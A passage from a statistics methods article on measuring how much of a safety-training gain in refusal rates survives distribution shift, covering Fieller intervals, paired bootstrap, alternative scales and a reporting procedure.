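| 87%, 58% | 3, 2 | no limits | 0.02 to 3.50 |

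The last column assumes that the trained model still refuses everything the reference model refused. Even under that assumption, a share of 0.67 measured from the fourth reference model is compatible with losing anywhere from none to almost two thirds of the gain. The two gains in the last row are only six and four requests, so the interval is at most a rough guide.

The intervals widen because the gain shrinks much faster than its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Between the second row and the last, the in-distribution gain falls from 60 points to 3. Its standard error falls from 3.9 points to 3.2 if each model gets different requests, and from 3.5 to 1.2 if both get the same requests.

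Using more requests reduces the uncertainty, but the number needed grows quickly as the reference model refuses a larger share of them. To get the standard error of the in-distribution gain down to a tenth of the gain, a researcher who gives both models the same requests needs about 11 if the reference model refuses none, about 570 if it refuses 75%, and about 3,200 if it refuses 87%.

### Resampling the same requests for both models

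Giving both models the same requests narrows the interval because some requests are easier to refuse than others. A test that happens to contain many blunt requests raises both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect. If each model gets different requests, one may get an easier set.

The interval has to take account of this pairing. A common way to do so is the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the test results:

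1. Draw 200 in-distribution requests at random from the 200 tested, allowing repeats.
2. Look up both models' results on the drawn requests and calculate the gain.
3. Do the same for the shifted test, then divide the second gain by the first.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

If the shifted test consists of translations of the in-distribution requests, the researcher should draw each request together with its translation, so that all four scores come from the same draw.

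Pairing helps less if training also removes some refusals. Let b be the fraction of requests that only the trained model refuses, and c the fraction that only the reference model refuses. With n requests, the standard error of the gain is:

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

In the fourth row of the table, the in-distribution gain is 30 requests. If the trained model gained 36 refusals and lost 6, the standard error would be 3.1 points instead of 2.5. If it also gained 28 and lost 8 under shift, the interval for the share would widen from 0.36–1.13 to 0.27–1.32.

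Resampling only the requests leaves out the variation between training runs and between judges. Plaut accounted for both by resampling test tasks, judges and seeds together.

### Fieller's method

The intervals in the table come from a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller developed for ratios of two averages. It tests each possible value of the share, s, and keeps those the data don't rule out. If s is the true share, the shifted gain minus s times the in-distribution gain should be zero apart from sampling error. Writing G for a gain and SE for its standard error, the method keeps every s for which:

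|G_out − s · G_in| ≤ 1.96 · √( SE_out² + s² · SE_in² )

This version applies when the two tests use unrelated requests. If one test is a translation of the other, the expression under the root also needs the term −2s · Cov, where Cov is the covariance of the two gains.

The fourth row of the table uses the same requests for both models. Its gains are 15 and 10 points, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1. A share of 1 is inside the interval because the left side is 5 points and the right side is about 6.5. A share of 1.2 is outside it because the left side is 8 points and the right side is about 7.3. The two sides are equal at 0.36 and 1.13, which are the limits of the interval.

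The result is not always an ordinary interval. A geometric explanation comes from von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. Plot the in-distribution gain on the horizontal axis and the shifted gain on the vertical one. The share is then the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Draw an ellipse around the point to represent the sampling error, and the interval contains the slopes of all the lines from the origin that touch the ellipse. There are three cases:

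- If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, the in-distribution gain is clearly different from zero and the interval has two ordinary limits.
- If it crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the in-distribution gain could be zero or even negative. The data then rule out only a band of values in the middle.
- If it contains the origin, both gains could be zero and the data rule out nothing.

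As an example of the second case, suppose the reference model refuses 88% in distribution and 20% under shift, and each model gets its own 200 requests. The gains are 2 points in distribution and 40 under shift, so the calculated share is 20. Fieller's confidence set includes every share above 4.8 and every share below −9.5. This set is awkward to report, but it correctly reflects that we can't tell whether the 2-point gain is real.

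Simpler methods always give two finite limits, which is a fault here. The delta method, for instance, approximates the ratio with a straight line. For the last row of the table, with different requests for each model, it gives an interval of −2.83 to 4.17, although the data rule out no value. As Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, statisticians have proved that any method that cannot produce unlimited intervals can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. The ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness, but a modified version avoids it by resampling the quantity that Fieller's method tests, rather than the ratio.

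When the denominator is well away from zero, the choice of interval method matters much less. For the fourth row with the same requests, the delta method gives 0.31 to 1.02 and Fieller's method gives 0.36 to 1.13. Treating the in-distribution gain as exact and dividing the shifted gain's interval by it is worse, because the resulting interval, 0.39 to 0.94, wrongly excludes a share of 1.

### Two published ratios of small differences

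Plaut's study contains a clear case of an unstable share. Besides asking how much of a safety gain survives helpfulness training, Plaut reversed the order and measured how much of a helpfulness gain survives safety training. The formula has the same structure, with the safety-trained model as the zero point:

(Helpfulness(H,S) − Helpfulness(S)) / (Helpfulness(H) − Helpfulness(S))

In the repeat with more trainable parameters (rank 64), the result for Qwen 2.5 7B at a β of 0.1 was −1.32, with a 95% interval from −10.40 to −0.24. The interval extends 9.1 below the estimate but only 1.1 above it, a lopsidedness typical of a ratio whose denominator may be close to zero.

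Plaut does not publish the rank-64 scores behind this value, so the size of the denominator is unknown. In the main experiment, the same model had a denominator of 0.39 points on the 3-point scale and a share of 0.01. If the denominator at rank 64 was 0.15, a share of −1.32 would mean that the model trained on helpfulness and then safety scored 0.20 points below the model trained on safety alone. A modest loss stated in points is much easier to interpret than −132% of a gain.

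Qwen's value also strongly affects the average for its group. The other three models had shares of 0.19, 0.32 and 0.17, which average 0.23. Including Qwen lowers the average to −0.16, with an interval from −2.44 to 0.17. Plaut warns that a small denominator could make the safety version of the measure unstable, but reports that this never happened. The safety results at rank 64 support that, since the widest interval runs only from 0.80 to 1.39.

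Sometimes it is better to leave a ratio out. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied safety routers, programs that decide which of several models should answer each request. It defined a router's deficit as its additional harm compared with the best single model. One adjustment made the deficit 10 to 25 times smaller. The paper includes this figure in its list of experiments but leaves it out of the findings "because it is a ratio of two small deficits". With a deficit of 5 percentage points, for example, a tenfold reduction leaves 0.5 points and a 25-fold reduction leaves 0.2, a difference of only 0.3 points.

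Another ratio in the same study had no such protection. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much it matters if a researcher uses the test results to pick the best single model. They divided the advantage this gives the single model by the most a perfect router could gain. Before running the analysis, they decided that a ratio of at least 0.1 would count as large enough to change a verdict.

Five of six test sets passed, but Bhatti and Vaddina's rule set no minimum for the denominator. On three of those five, a perfect router could have gained at most about 1.1 percentage points, and Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that these ratios divide one near-zero number by another. On XSTest, the ratio of 0.17 came from dividing 0.03 points by 0.18 points. On a test of 200 requests, 0.18 points is about a third of one request.

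### Points, room left and odds

A retained share treats every percentage point as equal. The alternative is to measure each gain as a fraction of the room left above the reference model's score:

(T − R) / (100 − R)

The entomologist W. S. Abbott published a correction of this form in 1925 for insecticide trials. Some insects die without any insecticide, so Abbott subtracted the death rate in an untreated control group from the death rate in the treated group, then divided by the control group's survival rate. Here, the reference model's refusals correspond to the control deaths.

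The two scales can lead to opposite conclusions. If the reference model refuses 40% in distribution and nothing under shift, the running example's trained model gains 50 points in distribution and 60 under shift. The retained share is 1.20, so the training appears to work better under shift. Dividing each gain by the room left above the reference model gives 50/60, or 0.83, in distribution and 60/100, or 0.60, under shift. The ratio is then 0.72, so the training appears to work worse under shift.

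| Reference refuses (in distribution, under shift) | Ratio of gains in points | Ratio of gains by room left |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40%, 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40%, 0% | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 0%, 40% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 30%, 20% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The second ratio equals the first multiplied by (100 − R_in) / (100 − R_out). So the two ratios agree when the reference model refuses equally often on both tests, and differ most when its refusal rate changes a lot under shift.

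Each scale depends on an assumption about what it means for training to work equally well on both tests. On the points scale, it means that training adds the same number of points to each, whatever the starting score. This can't hold near the top of the scale, where few points are left to gain.

The room-left scale assumes instead that equally effective training makes the model refuse the same fraction of the harmful requests that the reference model would have answered. Abbott's correction assumes that natural deaths and deaths from the insecticide are independent. The equivalent assumption for refusals is doubtful, because a reference model probably refuses the most obviously harmful requests and answers those that are harder to recognize. The remaining requests are then harder on the test where the reference model refuses more, and the room-left scale doesn't adjust for that.

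Room left is a useful second measure when headroom differs a lot, as it did between the two starting points in the curriculum experiment. But it too has a small denominator when the reference score is close to 100. Ivanova used the same formula to measure how far an edit to a model raised its compliance with harmful requests. In one language, compliance fell 16 points, from 88% to 72%, and the score was −1.30 because the model had started with only 12 points of room.

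Some researchers use odds ratios instead. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of requests not refused, and an odds ratio divides the trained model's odds by the reference model's. Researchers who compare training gains this way assume that equally effective training multiplies the odds by the same factor. Small changes in the refusal rate near 0% and 100% get a lot of weight. An increase from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does an increase from 50% to 67%.

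Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models, but readers easily mistake them for ratios of rates. A rise in the refusal rate from 40% to 90% gives an odds ratio of 13.5, although the rate has only slightly more than doubled. Odds ratios also cannot be computed when the reference model refuses nothing, because its odds are zero. A common correction adds half a request to every count, but the result then depends on the number of requests in the test. If the trained model refuses 60% of requests and the reference model refuses none, the corrected odds ratio is about 600 with 200 requests and about 6,000 with 2,000.

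No scale is correct for every purpose. Gains in points are the easiest to check, and readers can calculate the gains on other scales if the four scores are also reported.

### Averaging across shifts

If a researcher compares several shifted tests with one in-distribution test, using the same two models, every share has the same denominator. Averaging the shares then gives the same answer as averaging the shifted gains and dividing by that denominator. The answers differ when the denominators differ, for example because each shift has its own in-distribution test.

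| Shift | Gain in distribution | Gain under shift | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 2.50 |

The average of the three shares is 1.26, which suggests that training worked better under shift than in distribution. The average gain is 38 points in distribution and 26.7 points under shift, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.70. This method weights each share by its in-distribution gain, so shift C, whose share is the least reliable of the three, gets 3.5% of the weight instead of the third it gets in the simple average.

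The difference can go the other way in practice. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated their selection ratio for many pairs of models. On one test set, it was 0.57 when they divided the averages and 0.23 when they averaged the pairs' ratios. In Plaut's main experiment, the choice hardly matters because the denominators are similar. At a β of 0.1, the average of the four safety shares is 0.84, and dividing the average gains gives 0.82.

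Dividing the average gain under the shift by the average gain without it shows how much of the total gain survived, and is usually the safer summary. Averaging the surviving share across languages or tasks describes the typical case, but only if every denominator is large enough to trust. Either summary can hide a complete failure in one language or task, so the paper should also report each result separately.

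### A reporting procedure

The researcher should take the first two steps before seeing any test scores.

1. **Choose the reference model and give the reason.** State which decision the comparison is meant to inform, since that determines which model to subtract. Choosing after the test makes it possible to pick a flattering reference. Bhatti and Vaddina measured a related effect. When the test covered new categories of harm, the best single model picked from the test results had a harm rate 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower than the one picked from training data.

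2. **Set a minimum in-distribution gain.** Below it, report the gains in points and no share. With 200 requests per test and a trained model that refuses 90%, a gain of 20 points has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points, so 20 would be a reasonable minimum.

3. **Publish all four scores.** Give T_in, T_out, R_in and R_out on the same scale, with the number of requests behind each.

4. **Report refusals of harmless requests.** Test both models, in distribution and under shift. In a pool of 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the least harmful one refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

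5. **Describe how the reference model was made.** Name the checkpoint, its training stages and any safety data or refusals known to be in them. For a helpful-only model, say whether the developer left out refusals, trained against them or edited them away.

6. **Give the prompts and the scoring rule.** Include system prompts, templates and the judge's instructions, and count nonsensical replies separately from refusals.

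7. **Give an interval for the share.** Use Fieller's method or a bootstrap that keeps the requests paired, and state which sources of error it covers. Releasing both models' results on each request lets readers calculate the interval themselves.

8. **Repeat the calculation with a second reference model.** Choose one with different weaknesses, such as a base model alongside a matched control run. If the two shares disagree, report both.

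The minimum gain in step 2 selects which results appear, and chance can push a small gain above it. Franz warns of a similar problem, that reporting a ratio only when its interval has finite limits can leave the true confidence level of the reported intervals far below 95%. Publishing the gains for every test, including those without a share, lets readers see what the minimum excluded.

For the running example, with 200 requests per test and invented harmless-request rates, a short report could read as follows:

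> The trained model refused 90% of harmful requests in distribution and 60% under shift. An instruction-tuned control without safety data refused 30% and 20%. The gains over this control were 60 and 40 points, so the retained share was 0.67 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.81). The base model refused 40% on both tests, and the share measured from it was 0.40 (0.28 to 0.53). On harmless requests, the trained model refused 5% in distribution and 9% under shift, the control 2% and 3%, and the base model 4% and 4%. Before testing, we set a minimum in-distribution gain of 20 points.
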